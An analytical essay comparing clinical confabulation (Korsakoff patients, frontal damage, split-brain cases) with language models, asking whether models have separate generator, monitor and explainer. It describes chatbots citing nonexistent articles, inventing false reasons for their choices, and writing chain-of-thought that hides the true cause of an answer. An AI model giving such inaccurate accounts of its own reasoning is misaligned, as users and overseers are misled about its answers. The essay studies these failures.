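# Do language models have the separate generator and explainer that clinical confabulation presupposes?

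## What does it mean to say that a language model confabulates?

Confabulation is a term from neurology and psychiatry. Patients who confabulate give false accounts of their past, or of something they have just done, and appear to believe them. The philosopher Hirstein (2009), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, traces the technical use to German neurologists of the early 1900s, who applied it to the false memories of people with Korsakoff's amnesia, a severe memory disorder. Later writers extended it to patients with no obvious memory disorder. In the 2020s people began to apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers disagree about whether the term suits these models.

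In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot with no internet access for a study of sleep loss among lighthouse keepers. The chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist, giving two authors, a journal, a year and page numbers. When the user asks how it chose that article, it replies that it compared several studies and took the one with the largest sample. This explanation is also false, because the chatbot didn't compare any studies.

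The imaginary article is an *invented fact*, a false claim about the world or the past, presented as known. The story about the sample is an *invented reason*, a false account of why one gave an answer or did something. Either can occur without the other. A model could name a real article and tell the same false story about picking it, or name the imaginary one and then correctly admit that the title had merely sounded right. A library catalogue would show that the article doesn't exist. The story about the sample is false here only because the example stipulates it, and checking such a story from a real model would require finding out what happened inside the model.

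Writers on AI use "confabulation" for both invented facts and invented reasons. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, mean invented facts, including made-up references. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the word to invented reasons, and compares models' explanations with those of patients with brain lesions who sincerely misreport why they acted. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word in an unrelated technical sense, for a wrong answer that persists through any change made when running the model rather than training it.

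### Lies, guesses and mistakes

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch gave the shortest definition of confabulation, "honest lying". Hirstein spells this out as making a false claim without intending to deceive, but notes that a confabulated claim can be true by chance. For example, a patient with Korsakoff's amnesia who has repeatedly given the wrong day of the week might say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, having reached the answer the same way as before. For this reason, Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in the relevant evidence. In the minimal sense, then, to confabulate is to make a false or ungrounded statement without intending to deceive. Whether the word requires anything more is disputed.

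Bortolotti gives the example of Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Asked how long he has been married, Henry says four months, though the truth is thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they were adopted, which is also false. His second answer defends the first, but it is another invented fact because it is a claim about his life. He would have been inventing a reason if someone had asked what made him answer "four months" and he had given a false account of that. Similarly, a chatbot that was asked about its missing article and claimed that the journal had changed its name would be defending one invented fact with another.

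Confabulation is easiest to distinguish from lying, because someone who reports what they know to be untrue is deceiving. Whether a language model can intend anything is an open question, but this part of the definition requires only that there be no intent to deceive, so we can apply it without first assuming that the model has beliefs or aims. If models have no intentions, though, every falsehood they produce meets this requirement automatically.

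A guess can be as ungrounded and as honest as a confabulation, but the speaker offers it differently. A quiz contestant who says "Lyon?" knows she is guessing and would say so if pressed, whereas Hirstein describes confabulating patients as serenely certain. Max Coltheart and Martha Turner draw the same contrast in a definition that Bortolotti quotes, in which the person cannot retrieve the answer to a question but answers anyway instead of saying "I don't know". The chatbot in the example twice answered a question in this way.

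Simple error is harder to distinguish from confabulation. A student who repeats a wrong date from a bad textbook makes a false claim with no intent to deceive, and Hirstein concedes that the short definition counts this as confabulation. De Boer and colleagues exclude the equivalent case for models: a model that repeats a mistake from its training text, as the student did from the textbook, is misinformed and has not confabulated.

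When people explain their choices, the test for confabulation is different, because it depends on whether they are right about why they made the choice. Bortolotti imagines shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. Sylvia takes the pair on the right because she believes it is the brightest, and gives that as her reason. Although she is wrong about the stockings, she correctly reports why she chose them. Roberto takes the same pair only because of its position on the table. He is unaware of this influence and also says that the pair was the brightest. Roberto confabulates and Sylvia does not, although they say the same thing, so a transcript of their words would not show which of them was confabulating. Nor would a transcript of a chatbot explaining itself show whether the chatbot was confabulating.

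### The one-network objection

A language model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that there is no evidence that language models have sensory experiences. The case for "confabulation" is that models make things up, as confabulating patients do. *Confabulation* (2024) found that this term was becoming more common in public discussion, though researchers on language processing still often used it interchangeably with "hallucination".

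Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue against applying "confabulation" to chatbots because the term has too many senses in the clinical literature to clarify anything. Narrowing it to false memories does not help, in their view, because a chatbot has no remembered personal past to get wrong. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, which chatbots show no sign of doing. The objection about memory has some force when a chatbot invents facts, but less when it invents reasons for an answer, since it really did give that answer a moment earlier.

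Another objection concerns how patients and models are built, and it depends on distinguishing three jobs. The *generator* is the process that produces a memory, an answer or an action. The *monitor* checks what the generator produces and can block or correct it. The *explainer* produces an account of why the generator did what it did. We can then ask why no monitor stopped an invented fact, and whether the explainer that produced an invented reason had any access to the generator.

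Clinicians can often identify the part that has failed in a patient who confabulates. According to Hirstein's theory, damage has caused the patient to lose some memory or perception and has also disabled the monitor that would check what fills the gap. The classic case of invented reasons comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When an experimenter shows a command only to the right half, the left hand obeys it. The explanation comes from the left half, which controls speech but has no access to the command, so the patient invents a reason.

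A language model has no such lesion. The network that produced the imaginary article also produced the story about choosing it, and it produces correct answers to other questions by the same procedure. Pantsar and Fabry observe that mistakes like these are unlikely to come from faulty hardware or a bug in the code, and that a system that works by picking up patterns in its training data is bound to make some. The strongest form of the objection is that the clinical word describes a breakdown between parts, while a model has no separate parts and has not broken down. On this view, using the word "confabulation" for a model notes that two kinds of output look alike without explaining either. The word may also mislead by suggesting that the model contains a broken checker, or a true account of its reasons that the explainer cannot reach.

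Some researchers hold this position. Smith and colleagues chose the word "confabulation" partly for its anatomical associations. They liken a language model to a left hemisphere that has lost the restraint of the right, and propose that human overseers take over the right hemisphere's role. *The Character of Confabulation* turns the clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into measurements on a small language model. One of these measurements, the gap between the model's self-reported confidence and its actual confidence, serves as a stand-in for "failed self-monitoring", a description that presupposes a monitor.

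De Boer and colleagues come close to this objection. They keep the word "confabulation" but limit the likeness to observable behaviour, namely filling gaps and tending towards a coherent story. They hold that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally, because models lack the executive control that fails in patients. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a point similar to the other half of the argument, about explanation. It holds that a model's capacity to explain is "not a separate faculty" and says that answer and justification are both outputs of one function. But it draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people explaining a remark don't report on their neurons either, and that the process producing the explanation has no access to the brain's mechanism, so the same arrangement seems to hold in people. The premise that one function both answers and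 explains does not, by itself, distinguish models from humans.

### How a model answers and how it explains

How much we can conclude from there being one network depends on what that network does in each case. The basic account here follows Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). A language model is an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple units arranged in *layers*. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

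The network receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using information from other tokens in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the model can connect "it" to "the class". After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). One run from input text to these probabilities is a *forward pass*. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*, which depend on the text, while the weights are the same in every pass.

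A forward pass produces probabilities for only the next token. Given "To be or not to", the model might assign the highest probability to "be". The software picks a token, usually a probable one and often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Generating an article title of twelve tokens takes twelve passes.

When the user in the example asks how the model chose the article, the network again produces tokens to follow the text, which now contains the original request, the imaginary article and the new question. The result is a *post hoc explanation*, one requested after the answer has been given. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes it as a separate computation, a further forward pass that takes the finished answer as part of its input. This later computation may not use any of the internal states that led to the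 answer, and it could produce a plausible story from the visible text alone. But later passes can also read some stored numbers from earlier positions (the attention cache), so whether the explanation draws on those states is an open question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly notes that a model's explanation of a decision is often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision.

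Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought, can help to produce that answer, whereas a post hoc explanation cannot. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. Told to think step by step, the model writes that the squares of the legs add up to 169, that the third side is therefore 13, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. By the time it produces "30", the network's input includes the "13", so that written step can contribute to the answer.

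Reasoning written before an answer can still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later writes "the hypotenuse length of 13" without noting the change. Following the written steps would have given the wrong perimeter, so some of the work took place in the activations and was never written down. They also describe how written steps can hide the cause of an answer. If the question includes the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", the model may copy it as its own last step, answer 32, and never mention where the number came from. Written reasoning can thus contain invented reasons, as post hoc explanations can. But the test for written reasoning is whether the steps helped to produce the answer, whereas the test for a post hoc explanation is whether the explainer drew on what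 had produced the answer.

The one-network objection therefore rests on two claims. The first is that patients confabulate only when a monitor has failed or an explainer has been cut off from the generator, and that the word has no proper use without such a fault. Roberto is a difficulty for this claim because he has nothing wrong with his brain. The second is that a language model has no monitor that could fail and no explainer that could be cut off, because one set of weights produces both the answer and the explanation. The weights are the same, but the answer and the explanation come from different forward passes, and we can't infer from the shared weights how much the explanation draws on the passes that produced the answer. Either claim could be true while the other is false, so each has to be tested separately.

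## What has failed in the brains of patients who confabulate?

The one-network objection holds that patients confabulate because some part of the brain has failed, but clinicians disagree about which part. Memory loss can't be the whole cause, because many people with severe amnesia say that they don't remember. Most theories therefore add a second fault, usually in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets. This area is called the *orbitofrontal cortex* or, with slightly different boundaries, the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, compared patients with damage there to patients with damage to the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form and relive memories of events. They link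 confabulation to the rearmost part of the ventromedial area, and they know of no equivalent symptom in the hippocampal patients.

The theories also deal with different patients. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) sorts confabulation into four forms. Some patients add words to a list they are trying to recall in a memory test. Others give false answers in conversation, the form clinicians report most often. A few tell fantastic, implausible stories, usually during severe confusion, dementia or psychosis. Schnider himself studies the fourth form, *behaviourally spontaneous* confabulation, in which patients act on what they say. One of these patients, a retired psychiatrist recovering from a burst aneurysm in his hospital, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she worked there and had patients to see. In *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought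 to ongoing reality*, Schnider (2003) had objected to the common assumption that spontaneous confabulation is just a more severe version of the kind that questions provoke. If he is right, a theory can explain one form well and be wrong about the rest.

### Strategic retrieval

People often have to work to remember a particular event. Someone trying to recall last Saturday's dinner might first narrow the question down (there was a match that day, so she ate late), then use that as a cue to search her memory. A possible memory comes to mind, with an immediate feeling that it is or isn't right. If she has doubts, she can check it against other things she knows. Theories of *strategic retrieval* treat forming the cue, searching, the immediate feeling of rightness and the later check as separate processes, any of which brain damage can impair.

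Burgess and Shallice (1996) built a model of this kind from healthy volunteers' detailed accounts of remembering recent everyday events. They argued that damage to different components would produce the different patterns of error that confabulating patients show. For instance, a patient who cannot specify what to look for would keep retrieving the wrong memories, and one who cannot check what was retrieved would accept them. They also discussed patients' errors in terms of the errors that healthy people make, so on their view patients differ from healthy people more in how often their control processes miss an error than in the kind of error they make.

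Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch developed the best-known version of the theory. According to the summary in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017), monitoring can fail either at an early, preconscious stage that gives a memory its feeling of rightness or during the later, deliberate work of searching and verifying. An early failure can make even an intact later check useless, because a patient who feels certain has no reason to check. Dalla Barba and La Corte, who reject the theory, summarise its main claim in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015). Without strategic retrieval, the theory holds, memories come up by association alone, and the patient accepts the first idea that comes to mind.

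This would explain why the patient Henry said he had been married for four months. The question might bring back memories from early in his marriage. A healthy person in his position would reject them at once, if only because of his four children, but Henry accepts them and then has to explain the children. Moscovitch (1989) calls a story like the one about adoption a "secondary" confabulation, meaning one that explains away an inconsistency in an earlier confabulation.

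The strategic retrieval account separates the processes that bring memories to mind from those that guide and check them, and places the fault in the guiding and checking. It doesn't require a special process that makes up stories. Moscovitch cites the psychologist George Talland, who in 1965 described patients as rearranging their actual experiences using "the mechanisms of normal remembering". The same generator produces both Henry's false wedding date and his correct memories.

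Patients' mistakes on recognition tests support the idea that a check is missing. McCormick and colleagues report that confabulating patients accept even highly implausible descriptions of events as their own memories, including events that contradict what they know about themselves. Another result complicates this. After studying a list such as "hill, valley, range", healthy people often falsely recall having seen "mountain", but patients with ventromedial damage make this mistake less often. If they had simply lowered their standards for accepting a memory, they ought to make it more often. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the damage disrupts *schemas*, the general knowledge people build up over many similar experiences. That would explain both results, since a person needs a schema both to expect "mountain" and to notice that a story doesn't fit her life.

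Some patients also invent things when no memory is involved. The British Psychological Society described a study by Zannino's team of one patient, M.L., who was no more likely to confabulate when a memory was harder to retrieve. When she copied a simple line drawing, she added features that weren't there. When asked to define words, she gave their origins. The researchers concluded that confabulation is not closely linked to recollection. A single case can't show that this holds for most patients, and a general failure of checking might affect drawing as well as memory. But M.L.'s behavior is hard to explain if the fault lies only in how patients search their memories. The review *Confabulations (II)* nonetheless presents the latest version of the strategic retrieval model as the best able to combine the useful parts of its rivals.

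### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider's theory is narrower and rests on a more specific test. Participants watch a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and indicate when a picture has already appeared in the current run. In the first run they can rely on familiarity, because only the repeated pictures look familiar. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them are now familiar, and participants have to tell whether they remember a picture from this run or the earlier one. If a teapot appeared in the first run, the correct answer is still "no" when it first appears in the second run, and "yes" only when it appears again.

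Healthy people do this without particular effort. They make very few mistakes in the second run and respond about as quickly as in the first. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate also perform about as well in later runs as in the first. But patients who act on their confabulations make more and more *false positives*, answering "yes" to pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run. They do so even with 30 to 60 minutes between runs, while healthy participants have only about one minute. The patients whose false positives increased most were also the most disoriented, making the most errors when asked about the date, where they were and why they were there.

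The patients had different illnesses, but all those with a well-defined lesion had damage in the rear middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex or in areas directly connected to it. When Schnider's group overlaid the lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, the overlap was greatest in that part of the cortex. Brain scans showed activity in the same area when healthy people did repeated runs of the task.

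Schnider's group also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of healthy people during a similar task. In the first run, the brain's response to new pictures began to differ from its response to repeated ones at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. In the second run, pictures appearing for the first time in that run, which are the ones patients get wrong, produced a distinctive response much earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds. They did not evoke the negative signal at the front of the head that every other type of picture did. Schnider infers that the brain separates memories that concern the present from those that don't before the person recognises exactly what she is remembering. He calls this process *reality filtering*. Without it, any memory or plan that comes to mind feels as if it concerns the present, which is why the psychiatrist went to look for her patients.

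Almost all such patients eventually recover their sense of reality, sometimes after many months. In individual patients, recovery on the picture task predicted when they would stop confabulating, stop acting on false ideas and become oriented again. This supports the theory better than a difference between groups of patients would, because the two problems disappear together in the same person. It doesn't prove that one causes the other, since healing in the frontal lobes could improve both.

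Schnider argues that this filter uses the same brain signal as *extinction*, the process by which an animal learns that a reward no longer follows a cue. The filter doesn't judge whether a memory is plausible or work out where it came from. Monkeys with damage in the corresponding area have particular trouble with extinction, and neurons there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. His group gave amnesic patients a related task, asking them to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as the others, but they were slower to switch to the other face once the target stopped appearing where they expected it. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept expecting her patients even though she never found them when she went to look.

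Schnider denies that matching thought to reality depends on high-level monitoring, because even sea slugs and fruit flies are capable of extinction. He contrasts his task with tests of *source memory*, in which people consciously work out when or how they learned something. Such tests engage a different part of the frontal lobes, and poor performance on them does not predict this form of confabulation. His filter is still a monitor in the broad sense, because it checks what memory produces and can block it from being treated as current, but its check is much simpler than the deliberate checking in the strategic retrieval account. For Schnider, storing memories and sensing whether they concern the present are separate functions, and only the second has to fail for these patients to confabulate.

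He also describes the theory's limits. Only a minority of people with a typical orbitofrontal lesion confuse reality for long, and relatively few patients who confabulate in conversation have a faulty filter. The picture task may also be a poor predictor when researchers group patients by the cause of their brain damage without matching them for the severity of their amnesia.

Shanks, McGeown and colleagues, in *Awareness and confabulation*, describe a patient who does not fit Schnider's theory. The patient, a retired businessman of 74 with mild cognitive impairment, spontaneously told stories of fantastic exploits and magical powers. Yet he performed within normal limits when he had to suppress irrelevant items on a continuous recognition task. Schnider might class these stories as fantastic confabulation, which his theory doesn't claim to explain. In that case the case doesn't refute his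 theory, but it still shows that a patient can confabulate spontaneously with the filter intact.

### Dalla Barba's alternative

Dalla Barba and La Corte disagree with both theories because they don't think a monitor has failed. They point out that most confabulations are ordinary, and that a listener who doesn't know the patient can't tell them from true memories. A patient known as MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had accompanied a friend to the neurology department that day. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study from Dalla Barba's group, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5 per cent of all confabulations, and the most common kind by far came from the patients' habits. When asked what they did yesterday, patients in hospital often say that they went to work or had dinner at home as usual.

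Patients make similar mistakes about the present and the future. One tried to leave his hospital room because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to buy clothes. Dalla Barba and La Corte therefore see confabulation as a disorder of *temporal consciousness*, the ability to relive one's past, be oriented in the present and anticipate one's future. They distinguish this ability from impersonal knowledge of time. An amnesic patient may know who used to be president and suggest a likely medical breakthrough in the next ten years, yet be unable to remember any past dinner or imagine the next one.

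On their account, healthy people use temporal consciousness to pick out unique events, such as yesterday's walk along a canal. Confabulating patients have lost access to memories of unique events, so they apply the same process to habits and mistake them for particular events. Dalla Barba's group tested this by showing patients some items once and others four times. The confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once, but other amnesic patients did not.

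Dalla Barba and La Corte locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus. They hold that the hippocampus must be at least partly intact for someone to confabulate, and that the damage lies in areas that supply it with information. They count more than 20 such areas, which is why they think confabulation has no specific lesion site. On their account, the hippocampus places distorted material in the patient's own past, present or future, and nothing else has to fail. Destroying the hippocampus completely on both sides would abolish temporal consciousness, so the patient would have amnesia but would not confabulate.

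Schnider rejects this last claim, saying that hippocampal damage in confabulating patients can even be maximal. He and his opponents cite the same study of a patient with brain inflammation. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that the inflammation was severe in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right, so the patient had not lost both. They say that a confabulating patient whose hippocampi were both completely destroyed would count against their model. McCormick and colleagues found no hippocampal patients who confabulate, which gives Dalla Barba and La Corte some support. But McCormick and colleagues also report that patients with damage around the hippocampus can still tell currently relevant items from earlier ones. Schnider would predict this as well, because such patients still have the filter.

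The authors also dispute the old theory that patients confabulate to fill embarrassing gaps in memory. Researchers ask patients questions that almost nobody could answer, such as how they spent March 13, 1985, or who led Mexico in 1975. Confabulating patients usually say "I don't know", as healthy people and other amnesics do, so they have not lost the ability to admit ignorance. Schnider likewise found no link between gap-filling and confabulations that patients act on, though he thinks gap-filling explains some of the false answers they give in conversation.

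These answers also raise a question for theories of a failed monitor. If a patient accepts whatever comes to mind, why does he answer "I don't know" when asked about March 13, 1985? Perhaps the date brings nothing to mind, while questions about yesterday or about a marriage call up routines and old memories. If so, "I don't know" doesn't always show that a monitor is working, since the generator may have produced no candidate.

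Dalla Barba and La Corte's main objection to monitoring theories is that they put a little person in the brain, because an unconscious monitor could let only true memories through if it already knew which ones were true. This objection has some force against a monitor that verifies what a memory is about, but less against Schnider's filter, because the brain can signal that an expected outcome has failed to occur without anything having to judge whether a memory is true. They also doubt that the brain could verify a memory of last night's dinner within 300 milliseconds, but Schnider doesn't claim that it does. On his account, the filter responds only to whether the memory belongs to the present, before the person has recognised what it is about.

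They also point out that the picture task separates its runs by an hour at most, while patients confabulate about events from years ago. This criticism is harder to answer, because a person might confuse two runs of pictures for one reason and her old job with her present situation for another. The link with recovery suggests that the two problems are related, but it can't show that they have the same mechanism.

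### Can patients learn to stop confabulating?

If confabulation comes from a broken monitor, patients should have difficulty stopping. Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment in 20 patients with brain injuries who had been confabulating for at least three months without improvement. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks. The other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list, and five of them had the treatment afterwards.

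In each session the patient learned 12 items, such as words, pictures of celebrities or photographs from the patient's own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then went through every answer and showed the original material again, so the patient could see which answers were wrong. She told patients to think before answering and to leave a question unanswered rather than guess. Before and after the three weeks, the researchers gave each patient three similar sessions with different material and no feedback, and counted the confabulations.

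| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting list: before | Waiting list: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before and gave almost twice as many correct answers, so they had not reduced their confabulations by refusing to answer. The five patients who were treated after waiting also improved, to an average of 11 confabulations. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home. On standard memory tests the patients recalled no more than before but added fewer false items, which suggests that they had not simply recovered their memories.

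The researchers argue that patients would be unlikely to improve so quickly if the injury had destroyed the processes that check memories. They propose that an early stage of retrieval has gone wrong, while the later monitoring remains intact but isn't triggered. Normally, when two possible memories compete, the person feels uncertain and begins to check. In a confabulating patient, one memory wins too easily, so the person feels certain and doesn't check. After treatment, patients were more aware of their memory problems and less certain of the few confabulations they still produced. On this reading, the trial supports the early failure that Gilboa and Moscovitch describe, and is evidence against the idea that every confabulating patient has lost the capacity to check.

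But the trial gives this explanation only modest support. The researchers assigned patients to groups in sequence, and later by where they lived, rather than at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group. Patients on the waiting list received no comparable attention from a therapist, and the final tests closely resembled the training, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also analysed the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after they had the results. The treatment trained attention during learning as well as checking afterwards, so it is hard to tell what helped. The trial also does not test Schnider's theory directly, because about half of the patients had had strokes in the right side of the brain and the researchers did not give them his picture task.

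### When speech is cut off from its subject

The theories so far explain why patients say false things about their lives, but not why someone would give a false reason for something she has just done. To explain that, researchers often turn to cases in which the parts of the brain that produce speech have lost their connection to the parts that hold the relevant information.

The neurologist Norman Geschwind set out this idea in 1965, in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*. He argued that many symptoms arise from damage to the fibres between areas of the brain, even when the areas themselves still work. For example, a patient whose visual areas have lost their connection to the speech areas may see an object but be unable to name it. Geschwind observed that such patients often give a wrong name instead of admitting that they can't name the object. He proposed that this happens because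 the speech areas no longer receive any message from the visual areas, not even the message that there is nothing to see. A person in a dark room can say that it is dark because her visual areas are still connected to her speech areas. Without that connection, the speech areas respond to whatever other activity reaches them.

The most famous example comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the connection between the two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Researchers can therefore flash a picture briefly on the left side so that it reaches the right hemisphere but not the left, which controls speech.

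In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a young patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a snow shovel. When they asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The first half of this explanation was probably true, because his left hemisphere had seen the claw. That hemisphere had no access to the snowy scene, but it could see that the left hand had picked a shovel, and it produced a reason that fitted what it could see.

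Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of a person's behaviour from whatever information is available. On this view the interpreter isn't damaged. It had access only to the claw and the two chosen pictures, and the shed was a reasonable guess from those. The guess was a confabulation because P.S. was certain of it.

Disconnection alone doesn't explain that certainty. When researchers flash a picture only to the right hemisphere and ask a split-brain patient what he saw, he typically says that he saw nothing, which is true of the hemisphere that speaks. P.S. could have said that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel. One difference is that he had an action in front of him to explain and some relevant information to explain it with. A complete theory would also have to explain why nothing alerted him that part of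 the cause was missing, so it might have to include a monitor as well as the disconnection.

Researchers have since argued over how divided split-brain patients are. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* that two patients could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could respond with either hand, but could not compare pictures on opposite sides. They concluded that the surgery had split the patients' perception without creating two conscious subjects. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere can cue the other, for instance through small movements, and that some information may travel by connections the surgeons did not cut.

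P.S. could have confabulated even if he had only one mind, as long as the snowy scene never became available to his speech. The possibility of cueing and leftover connections matters more than how many minds he had, because either could have let some trace of the snow reach his left hemisphere and influence what he said. An explainer may be only partly cut off, and we can't tell from its account how much it received, since P.S. might have told the same story about the shed either way.

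### A failed monitor and a cut-off explainer

Henry and P.S. both say false things in good faith, but different faults would explain what they say. If the monitoring theories are right, Henry makes a false claim about his life because his memory produces a candidate answer and the check that should stop it fails or never begins. The theories don't require his brain to hold an accurate memory of the event he is asked about, and it may not hold one. In P.S., the process that chose the shovel worked well, since a shovel is a sensible match for a snowy scene. The correct explanation depended on information in his right hemisphere that wasn't available to his speech.

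These faults also call for different remedies. With feedback, Henry might learn to doubt his answers and to use whatever checking ability he still has, as the patients in the Spanish trial seem to have done. P.S. could learn to say that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel, but his left hemisphere still wouldn't know about the snow unless someone restored its connection to the right hemisphere or showed it the scene directly.

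The one-network objection, that a single network produces both an answer and its explanation, often treats invented reasons and invented facts as the same problem. The objection matters for invented reasons, where the question is whether the explainer has access to what caused the answer. It has little bearing on why a chatbot invents an article or a journal, because a chatbot can do that without a separate explainer, just as Henry can get the length of his marriage wrong without one.

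Another part of the objection is that a model produces its false answers by the same procedure as its true ones. According to the strategic-retrieval theory, patients do too, since ordinary remembering supplies both. Henry differs from a healthy person, on that theory, in what happens after a memory comes to mind. The comparison for invented facts therefore depends on whether a model has anything that checks its answers, and whether that check can fail or go unused. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right, even this test is too strict, because patients can invent facts when the generator receives distorted material and no monitor has failed.

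Smith and colleagues mix the two in a different way. They write mainly about invented facts, but they compare the model to a left hemisphere without the restraint of the right. In the split-brain experiments, though, the left hemisphere lacks information, and the right doesn't check what it says. Human overseers who catch a chatbot's false references would do the work of Henry's missing monitor, but they wouldn't give the chatbot better access to its reasons.

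A model could have no monitor and still explain its answers by drawing on the states that produced them. Even with a monitor that reliably catches invented articles, it could use only the visible text to explain why it chose a real one, much as P.S. explained the shovel.

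## Does confabulation require damage or a separate system?

Henry had frontal brain damage, and surgeons had cut the main connection between P.S.'s hemispheres, so both had an identifiable physical fault. Whether confabulation requires such a fault depends on the definition. Some definitions specify a cause, such as a failed monitor, and nothing counts as confabulation without it. Others, which philosophers call *epistemic* definitions, describe only what is wrong with the claim as knowledge, for instance that the speaker has no good grounds for it. These seem to apply to any speaker, however its brain or program works.

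### Definitions by cause and by epistemic fault

Pantsar and Fabry note that Hirstein distinguishes a mnemonic, a linguistic and an epistemic concept of confabulation. The original, mnemonic concept covers only false reports of memories. It requires a speaker who has memories to report, but it does not require damage or a separate system. Hirstein thinks this concept is too narrow because it excludes patients who deny that they are blind or paralysed.

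Under the linguistic concept, as in the phrase "honest lying," confabulation is a kind of statement. Architecture doesn't matter, so a chatbot that cites a nonexistent article qualifies. But the concept also includes anyone who makes an honest mistake, and it leaves out people who confabulate without speaking. Some researchers have used the word for patients who added features to a drawing they were reproducing from memory, or who pointed to a fabric sample to show which texture they had felt.

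Hirstein's own definition of confabulation is epistemic, and none of its six conditions refers to the brain. Suppose a man who retired twenty years ago says he spent yesterday at the office doing the inventory. He confabulates if he claims this, believes it and is confident of it, and if his thought is ill-grounded and he doesn't know that it is but should.

Hirstein explains confabulations by his theory of double damage, a two-phase account in which a damaged memory or perceptual system produces an ill-grounded thought and the brain's executive processes then fail to reject it. This account requires a generator and a monitor that can fail separately. His definition also depends on this architecture, because he takes "should know" to mean that the patient wouldn't make the claim if his executive processes were working properly. A healthy brain is the standard for a patient, but there is no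 obvious equivalent for a chatbot. We could compare the chatbot with a better model or ask what it could have detected from its own activations, and the two comparisons might give different results.

There need not be a single monitor. Hirstein notes that the failures can be very local, so a patient can be sensible about everything except, say, a paralysed arm. He suggests that people may have a set of monitors, each covering some of their thoughts, though he also allows for a general monitor that works on only some thoughts. If models resemble people in this respect, a model might catch its arithmetic errors but miss its false references.

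Hirstein doesn't restrict the term "confabulation" to patients. In *Confabulation and delusion*, a review of his 2005 book, Langdon explains that Hirstein includes healthy adults who make up excuses or deceive themselves, and that he thinks the checking error is common to all cases. So although his theory starts from brain damage, it requires only a failure to check a thought, which can also happen in a healthy brain.

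Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, give three reasons for defining confabulation by its epistemic features. It occurs in healthy people as well as in several illnesses, the impairments behind it probably have different bases in the brain, and no single theory explains how it arises. A definition that named one cause would therefore have to take sides among Schnider, Dalla Barba and the strategic retrieval theorists. An epistemic definition avoids this and requires neither damage nor a separate system.

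But such definitions tend to include too much. Bortolotti and Cox find that existing definitions don't give sufficient conditions for confabulation. Definitions of delusion have the same problem. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* (2013) points out that the usual marks of a delusion, such as being implausible, badly supported and hard to revise, fit many racist and superstitious beliefs equally well.

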